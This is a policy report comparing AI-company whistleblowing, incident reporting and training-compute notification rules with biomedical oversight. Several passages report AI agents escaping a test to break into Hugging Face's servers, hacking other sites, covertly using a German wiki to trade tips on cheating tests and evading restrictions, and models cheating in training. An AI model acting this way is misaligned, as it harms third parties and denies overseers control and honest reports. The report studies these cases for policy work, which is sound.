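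In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) draws the harsher conclusion that OpenAI has policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. They note that Altman called giving outside evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals. The authors include people who help AI whistleblowers, so they are advocates, and they had no special access to OpenAI's evidence. The timing is suspicious, but a company about to open its records to more outsiders would also have had an honest reason to check who was sharing what.

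OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. One of its research leaders told staff in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three former employees say their colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, but employees who can't tell which conversations could get them dismissed have good reason to avoid all of them. At the end of October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman to ask him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

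California's SB 53 would probably not have helped Korbak or Balesni, even if OpenAI fired them for what they told outsiders, because private evaluators are not on the law's list of recipients.

### The channels that companies have published

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. Staff can go to a manager, human resources or the legal team, or use a hotline if they want to stay anonymous. The policy also confirms that they may report to government agencies.

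Anthropic included its reporting channel in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for developing more capable models. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that officer could go to a board member. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial cases. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, which addressed the first request in the 2024 letter.

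That channel was for breaches of a policy that Anthropic had written and could amend. An employee who thought the policy itself was too weak had no breach to report. OpenAI's policy is broader, but an employee who reports a danger through it still depends on colleagues to decide whether the danger is real.

SB 53 sets a legal minimum for large developers' internal channels, but it doesn't require companies to tell the public how many reports they receive, and none of the leading companies seems to publish regular figures. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's hotline receives 200 serious warnings a year or none. In biomedicine, the Office of Research Integrity publishes an annual count of allegations and findings, which is discouraging but lets outsiders see that there may be a problem.

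In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven leading companies on safety and gave none better than a C+ overall. It found that OpenAI alone had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so only after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms. Publishing a policy lets employees compare companies before they accept a job and lets lawyers find gaps before someone relies on it, but doesn't show that managers follow it.

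Some organisations advise insiders who don't trust their company's channel or aren't sure whether they have anything to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch helped found, runs a service called Third Opinion that puts insiders' questions to independent experts without asking for confidential details. An engineer could ask whether a certain kind of test failure is normal in the industry. Scorah co-founded Psst.org, which lets people deposit information in an encrypted digital safe. Psst.org's lawyers can look for others who have described the same problem, so that nobody has to come forward alone.

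These groups have no power to inspect a company or protect a job. They can help someone decide what to report and where, but there are still too few recipients who can act on a report.

### What biomedicine has that AI lacks

Biomedical whistleblowers often fare badly, but they have more institutions to turn to.

| | Biomedicine | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of a violation | Yes for faked or stolen work; long-standing rules on consent and ethics approval | No common definition; each company writes its own safety policy, and a few laws add duties |
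| Outside regulator | Drug regulators and federal research offices, with gaps for private work | The EU's AI Office and some state officials; no US federal regulator with clear authority over catastrophic AI risks |
| Funder's leverage | Strong when a researcher needs public grants | Weak, because most money comes from investors and customers |
| Ethics committee | Must approve a study on people before it starts | No general equivalent; companies rely on their own safety groups and evaluators they invite |
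| Public record of findings | Some misconduct findings and retractions, though many inquiries stay secret | Mostly what companies and their evaluators choose to publish |
| Financial reward | 15% to 30% of federal money recovered under the False Claims Act | Nothing specific to AI safety; possible if a company defrauded investors or the government |
| Confidentiality agreements | Common in commercial trials, less so for academic work | Standard, and they cover most of what employees know |
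| Equity | Unusual for university staff, common in start-ups | A normal part of pay |

The biggest obstacle to reporting inside AI companies is the lack of an agreed definition of misconduct. A postdoc who finds a fabricated graph only has to show that it is fabricated, because everyone accepts that inventing data is wrong. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to prove the facts and also persuade people that releasing it would violate some standard. AI companies do have detailed rules about confidential information, so in a dispute it is often easier to show that the employee broke a rule than that the company did.

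Equity also gives AI employees a reason to stay silent that most university scientists don't have, even if no contract threatens to take the equity away. If someone holds $2 million in shares and their report of a danger lowers the company's value by 5%, they lose $100,000. Most potential witnesses at an AI company have a stake in it, whereas only a few advisers and investors in He Jiankui's circle had a stake in his companies.

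A reward could offset that loss for someone who shows that a company lied to investors about its safety tests, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. The SEC offers nothing to an employee whose company has honestly disclosed that it is taking a serious risk.

### Where AI insiders are better placed

Only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas American research regulators have to cover thousands of institutions. Many safety staff know their counterparts at other companies and can reach senior leaders at their own. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives. A junior technician at a large hospital would struggle to reach people that senior. But it is harder to stay anonymous in a small team.

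AI systems can also leave a more complete record than a medical procedure does. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, logs may show its commands and sometimes its written reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face incident and described how OpenAI's agents had behaved. An employee who points investigators to a log doesn't have to rely on memory or persuade colleagues to testify. But OpenAI holds the records and decides who may see them, and METR and Redwood called their investigation brief. Outsiders sometimes discover safety incidents themselves, so Nolan (2026) overstates the problem in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by saying that the public for now learns only what AI companies choose to reveal about them. But outsiders can't discover much about a model that never leaves the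 company.

Press attention is the clearest advantage that reporting in AI has over reporting in biomedicine, where William Halford's herpes patients waited years for anyone to notice what had happened to them. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies cared more about winning than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within a month the speaker of the New York City Council had invited him to testify at a hearing with representatives of AI companies (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

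But publicity suits some reports better than others. The posts Huamani quotes are about a race towards superintelligence and don't describe a violation that an inspector could check. A technical report that a company skipped one test would probably attract far fewer readers, although an official could do more with it. Coxon also resigned before he spoke, so his case doesn't show that an employee can go public and keep their job.

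AI employees have gained some protection by speaking out in large groups. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. A company can't easily dismiss hundreds of its own staff. He Jiankui's confidants never had this protection, because he told many of them separately. Acting as a group works for opinions that people can share openly, but not for a secret that only three people know.

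### Biomedical failures that could recur

The employer still judges complaints against itself. At the Karolinska Institute, four doctors convinced an independent investigator, but the institute's head overruled him. At OpenAI, the company investigated the three employees, decided that they had broken its rules and did not release the evidence. The employees could write to its oversight bodies only after they had lost their jobs. Their accusation may be wrong, but no outside body has examined the evidence and concluded that it is.

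The Karolinska doctors also had to defend how they had gathered evidence from confidential medical records. Evidence of danger inside an AI company is nearly always confidential too. An employee who collects it or shows it to an evaluator will often break a policy, or come close enough that a manager can claim they did. If companies strictly enforce such policies only when the information is embarrassing, the policies will effectively ban reporting, even if nobody intended that.

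Outside evaluators could give false reassurance, much as the supposed ethics approval did to He Jiankui's confidants. An engineer who hears that METR has looked at an incident may assume that METR saw everything and drop a concern that nobody has checked. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, so they have a reason to avoid public disputes with them. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have had nothing useful to add, but a regulator with a legal right to the records would have less to lose by speaking.

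Companies need to be able to dismiss people who leak. An employee who works with evaluators may know how to get past a model's safeguards, and a careless message could do harm. OpenAI could protect itself and still give staff the clearer rules the three former employees ask for by writing down what such a person may share and letting evaluators request the rest directly. Before the company dismisses anyone who works with an evaluator, the board committee described in the accord could review the evidence and hear the employee's reply.

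Something similar could still settle the October dispute. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing. The two sides could choose an arbitrator to read the file in confidence and publish only a conclusion. This would reveal no trade secrets, and the remaining staff would learn whether they can lose their jobs for talking to METR.

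## Incident reports from AI companies and discovery by outsiders

Since 1 January 2026, California has required AI companies to report certain failures of their models, so the state doesn't have to rely on employees to speak up. The European Union has a similar rule. Yet the public first heard from outsiders about the two OpenAI incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026.

### What companies have to report

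California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

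Only deception counts without any harm, and even then not during a test meant to provoke it.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the enacted text, the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has more time after an incident to report it. An analysis for the California State Assembly, however, describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself.

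The public will see very little of these reports. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from public-records requests. The office may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government, though CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrets may be blacked out. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymized totals. Since only a few companies train frontier models, readers of a summary that counted two incidents would have to guess which company had them and whether it had fixed the problem.

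New York's law sets a shorter deadline. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied to the incidents of 2026.

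In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

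A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

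### Alarming behaviour with no duty to disclose it

The September 2026 Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) identified a gap in American law. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour also leaks data, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when certain personal data leaks. If a model escapes from a test but does no measurable damage, the incident can fall outside all of these rules.

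SB 53 only partly fills the gap. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, so only the law's provision on deception could apply. A state lawyer could argue that it does apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not trying to provoke deception. But the lawyer would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. OpenAI would make that judgement first, and could easily decide it had nothing to report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

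European law has a different weakness, because the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said an internal research model, never intended for release, was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. This may not be a complete defence, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of that model with more safeguards. If the duty to report applied, the code's five-day limit would have expired around 25 July, counting from when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

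Merken and Scarcella report that a bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes damage.

### Who learned first in 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating with one another in an unplanned way and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company took a compromised system offline. It resumed its hacking tests two days later.

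The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies worked out on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident.

In their October commentary, Koch and colleagues criticise OpenAI for disclosing the breach only after Hugging Face had. OpenAI did disclose it second, but says it published the day after it made the connection. Its handling of the earlier warnings is harder to defend, and the company concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

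The second case began in May, when OpenAI's agents started using DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, as a message board. They exchanged tips on cheating in tests and getting around the company's restrictions. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) first reported the case on 4 September and quoted two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

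| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| What happened when | 11–13 July, after warnings from late May onwards | From May, for about two months |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources |
| When outsiders knew | Hugging Face, by 16 July | A site moderator was deleting pages in June; researchers identified the agents in late August |
| Notice to an authority | None mentioned in OpenAI's account of its response | The Commission had a report by 7 September but won't say when it arrived |
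| First publication | Hugging Face, 16 July | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
| OpenAI's own statement | 21 July | 5 September |

The Next Web treats the wiki case as a failure of detection because outside researchers found it. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI had detected it and the failure was in reporting. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki activity. It denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation and says the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It promised to publish one within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

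That defence is partly right, because the agents' messages fell under neither the code's deadline for security breaches nor its deadline for serious harm. But a company can answer a direct question without a standard. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

The filing date of the European report is not public, so it is unclear whether the reporting duty worked. If OpenAI filed the report in August, the duty worked, even though the public couldn't see it. If OpenAI filed it after 4 September, the Commission probably learned of the incident from the news. The Commission could settle this by publishing the date, which would reveal no trade secrets.

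The moderator's role was similar to that of the Chinese registry staff who queried He Jiankui's entry. The evidence was public and someone responsible for the site was dealing with it, but only an outsider who knew what to look for recognised its importance. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only the reports from companies, and a volunteer who runs a German wiki is unlikely to think of contacting a California agency.

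Koch et al. cite press reports from late September that OpenAI's agents had also been involved in incidents at an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The two companies may have looked harder once they knew what could happen, or felt safer admitting it once OpenAI had. Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases remain undisclosed.

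Governments depend less on companies' reports when they run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' models, so if a model misbehaves in one of its tests, the institute already has the records. It can compare them with the developer's account, and it has less reason than the developer to protect the model's reputation.

But a government tester sees only its own tests. It would have had no records of the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's internal tests. The public also learns of a result only if the tester or the developer publishes it.

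### How drug trials handle bad news

Drug regulators have required early warnings for decades. In the United States, the sponsor of a drug trial must send the FDA an urgent report when a participant has a reaction that meets all of these conditions:

- It is serious, which includes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability.
- It is unexpected, meaning that the document describing the drug's known effects does not list it.
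- There is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

The sponsor of a drug trial has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The sponsor must also warn every investigator who is testing the drug. The FDA can stop the trial by ordering a clinical hold. Sponsors must also report animal results within 15 days if they suggest a significant risk to people. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to report alarming results from their own tests.

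| | US drug trial | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | Serious harm of a listed kind |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 7 for a death or threat to life | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
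| Warning signs from tests | Reportable if they suggest a significant risk to people | Only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No clear duty |
| Power to stop the work | The FDA can halt the trial | None | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market |

California's ordinary reporting deadline is the same as the FDA's. AI law mostly lacks a definition of a reportable event that includes warnings, and a regulator who can stop a test inside a company. Federal law lacks both, and it has no reporting deadline either.

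The Hugging Face case suggests how much the definition matters. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw around 26 May, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on about 10 June, a month before the break-in. If only the 27 June alert had triggered the duty, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. An earlier report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own staff saw the June activity and let the test continue, but a regulator would have had less reason than they did to want the test finished.

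The comparison with drugs has limits. In a drug trial, participants receive a known dose and doctors examine them, while an AI company may run thousands of tests on a model that changes every week. "Unexpected" is also easier to define for a drug. Regulators could borrow the FDA's method and compare a model's behaviour with the risks its developer has already described in writing.

Drug reporting also fails when the people running a trial avoid the regulator, as happened with the undisclosed death in Shanghai. The FDA normally keeps a sponsor's safety reports confidential while the trial continues, so the public may not learn of a problem even when the regulator does.

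### Too many reports

The usual objection to a broader duty is that companies would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports. According to OpenAI's technical report, models commonly cheat in training and tests, for example by taking shortcuts to a good score. If companies had to file a full report on every shortcut, the office receiving the reports would soon stop reading them.

Drug regulators have also received many uninformative reports. In 2016 Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA published an audit of 160 urgent safety reports on cancer drugs, of which only 22 (14%) were informative. Many sponsors reported events that the patient's illness could easily explain, probably because nobody is penalized for reporting too much. The FDA had already tried to discourage such reports by clarifying when a sponsor should suspect the drug. It kept the reporting requirement, since dropping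 it would have meant losing the informative reports too.

In a Carnegie report, Ziosi describes triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. These aims conflict only if California handles every report the same way.

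The LessWrong forum proposal *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes how incidents could be sorted. Some events would be escalated immediately, before anyone confirmed harm. These include a developer's loss of control over a model, stolen model weights and help with weapons of mass destruction. For all other incidents, staff would first check whether the incident was part of a larger pattern, then rate the harm on a five-level scale. They would also identify near misses that exposed a risk other developers might share.

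The Hugging Face breach would qualify immediately as a loss of control. The wiki case depends more on the pattern check, because any one of the 15,000 odd messages on a forgotten website would be trivial on its own.

Suppose a company records 2,000 strange behaviours a month and an official needs half a day to assess each one. Assessing them all would take 1,000 working days, or nearly 50 full-time staff. If only 1% met the conditions for an urgent report, one person could assess those 20 in two weeks. The company could send the other 1,980 as monthly counts by type, so that officials would notice a sudden rise. Drug sponsors similarly leave less urgent reactions for a yearly report. The company would still do the first sorting, so officials would need the right to inspect a random sample of the incidents it had called minor.

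*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries, and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. American aviation uses both. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

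AI companies might be similarly willing to share near misses with a body that could not fine them. That body would need permission to alert a regulator in an emergency. Companies would have to know in advance what counted as an emergency, or they would have the same reason to hold back as they do now.

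## Notifying governments of large AI training runs

Incident reports reach the authorities only after something has gone wrong. If developers had to announce large training runs in advance, as doctors register clinical trials before enrolling the first patient, the authorities could learn of powerful models much earlier. Officials could then ask about the developers' plans, prepare their own tests, and look for large runs that nobody had announced.

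Such a rule needs a measure of size that the developer can work out in advance. Most laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as compute, model size and the amount of data increase. Before anyone can test a model, its training compute therefore gives a rough idea of how capable it will be.

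### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a large number of adjustable values called parameters. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard model, the compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

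A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below California's of 10²⁶. The example is close to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the formula's result.

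Anyone who knows the hardware can check the estimate another way. Suppose a developer uses 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity on average. The chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so the run takes about 65 days.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can take a lot of compute. California's SB 53 counts both stages, so a model that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its main run and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards would cross the law's threshold, although the main run alone would not. The formula also leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the compute used to generate training text with other models.

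Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should then be the number used per token. For example, a model that uses 100 billion of its 2 trillion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens requires 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold.

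### The American order of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report planned and ongoing training, explain how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

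The White House said in January 2024 that it had used these powers to make developers report. That September the department proposed permanent rules requiring companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. It expected the rules to cover no more than 15 companies. They were still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department does not seem to have published any of the reports, so outsiders can't tell which runs companies disclosed or whether officials learned anything useful from the reports.

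### The European notification duty

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their computing power well ahead, so they usually know before training begins. The Commission's 2025 guidelines tell them to estimate the training compute before the main run.

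If a company settles on the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run on 1 March and starts it on 1 April, it should notify the Commission by 15 March. The run would cross the threshold after about 18 days, on 19 April. If the company didn't realise until then how large the run would be, the notice would be due by 3 May. Training would continue until early June, so even the later notice would arrive before the model was finished.

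The notice only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means the compute estimate. The company may also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject that argument. The company doesn't need permission to start training.

This duty has applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring it. Since 2 August 2026, a company that fails to notify has risked the same fines as one that fails to report a serious incident. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new bans, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It does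 not seem to have changed the notification duty.

The notification duty may have the same gap as the duty to report incidents. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, by the lawyer Zhang Ying (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. A company could argue that it doesn't have to give notice of an internal research model, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, however large it is.

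Very little is public about the notices companies have filed. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets, but there was no sign of one by early December 2026. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. A list might legitimately omit some of these, because developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply with the Act.

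The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies received them, but that the Commission has not published the full list.

### What American law requires now

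No American law seems to require a company to notify the government before a training run. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which companies it covers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started, and it doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it releases it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how their internal use of frontier models could cause a catastrophe. These summaries could reveal an unreleased model, but only to officials, because the statute (reproduced by the law firm Sidley) exempts the summaries from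 public-records requests.

California will find it hard to adjust the threshold because the legislature would have to adopt any change. A state department can recommend a new threshold each year, but cannot set it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the legislature dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition, partly to win over opponents. Lawmakers acknowledged in their findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

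In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would set national rules that depend on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties, which include audits and incident reports but no notice of training. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act's supporters outlined a revised version in November.

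California may act sooner. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that include independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Anyone testing during training has to know that the run exists, so the testing would achieve much of what a notice does. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the proposals from January.

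### How a training notice differs from a trial registration

| | Trial registration | EU training notice |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the first participant enrols | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross the threshold |
| Who can read it | Anyone | The Commission; the public should get a list of models |
| Contents | The study's purpose, methods, participants and planned outcomes | Evidence that the model meets the condition, mainly its compute |
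| Who checks it | Registry staff, with limited means, and any outsider who searches | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |
| Cost of not filing | Leading journals may refuse the paper; fines are possible but rare | A fine, and possibly restricted access to the European market |
| Separate approval of the work | An ethics committee must give it | None |

The AI Office has much stronger powers than the staff of a trial registry. But it was outsiders who recognised what He Jiankui's registration meant, and they could do so only because it was public. If a training notice stays confidential, only a few officials can spot a problem in the notice.

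Companies have a reasonable case for confidentiality, since an announcement months before release would reveal to competitors how much a company was spending and roughly when to expect its new model. The Commission could protect companies by delaying publication, for instance by publishing the developer's name, the month and the approximate size of the run when the model is released, or after a year if it is not released. That would be too late to warn anyone about the run itself, but outsiders could discover that a company had failed to give notice.

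Journals have little influence over AI companies, many of which no longer publish how they train their models. But these companies need customers, and the EU can already restrict sales in its market. They also need computing power. If data-centre operators were allowed to run large jobs only for developers who had notified the government, an unannounced training run would be difficult to start.

A large training run is also harder to hide than William Halford's injections in a hotel room, because it needs a lot of electricity and, usually, thousands of specialised chips. But a patient developer could use fewer chips, since 1,000 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days at the speed assumed earlier.

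### Reports from data centres

A government can check a developer's report of the size of a run if the owner of the computers reports it too. The 2023 order included an early version of this idea, requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. It also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

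California nearly adopted a similar rule in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the bill with SB 53 and New York's law, which place duties only on developers. In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records of large customers and help governments verify what those customers report.

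Suppose a developer rents 16,000 chips for 65 days and tells the government that its training run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The chips' operator doesn't know the model's design, but it knows that the chips could have performed up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. If the developer's figure were right, the chips would have run at only 9% of their capacity, and an official would have good reason to ask why the developer rented so many.

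The developer may have an innocent explanation. It may have used most of the chips to run hundreds of small experiments or to serve its customers, neither of which counts towards a single model's training. The operator could use network traffic and power use to distinguish these activities from a large training run, though customers will object to detailed monitoring. A dishonest developer could also divide a run among several operators, each of which would see too little to report. A government would have to combine their records to see the whole run.

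Reports from data centre operators add the least when an AI developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, because the developer is then reporting on itself. An independent check would have to come from electricity suppliers, chip makers' sales records or an inspector.

### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that weaken the case for California's threshold. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The figures include operations used for reinforcement learning,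 according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

California's threshold may therefore miss some of the world's best models. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks it probably has. But the law's rules on release reports and incidents apply to frontier models, so a strong model below 10²⁶ FLOP falls outside them even when its developer is covered.

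A fixed threshold misses more capable models over time because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. As an invented example, suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below California's threshold in about eight months and the European one in less than three years. The model would be just as dangerous, and more people could afford to train it.

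*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 did not apply. The threshold is at most part of the reason, since the law mostly excludes incidents in which nobody is hurt.

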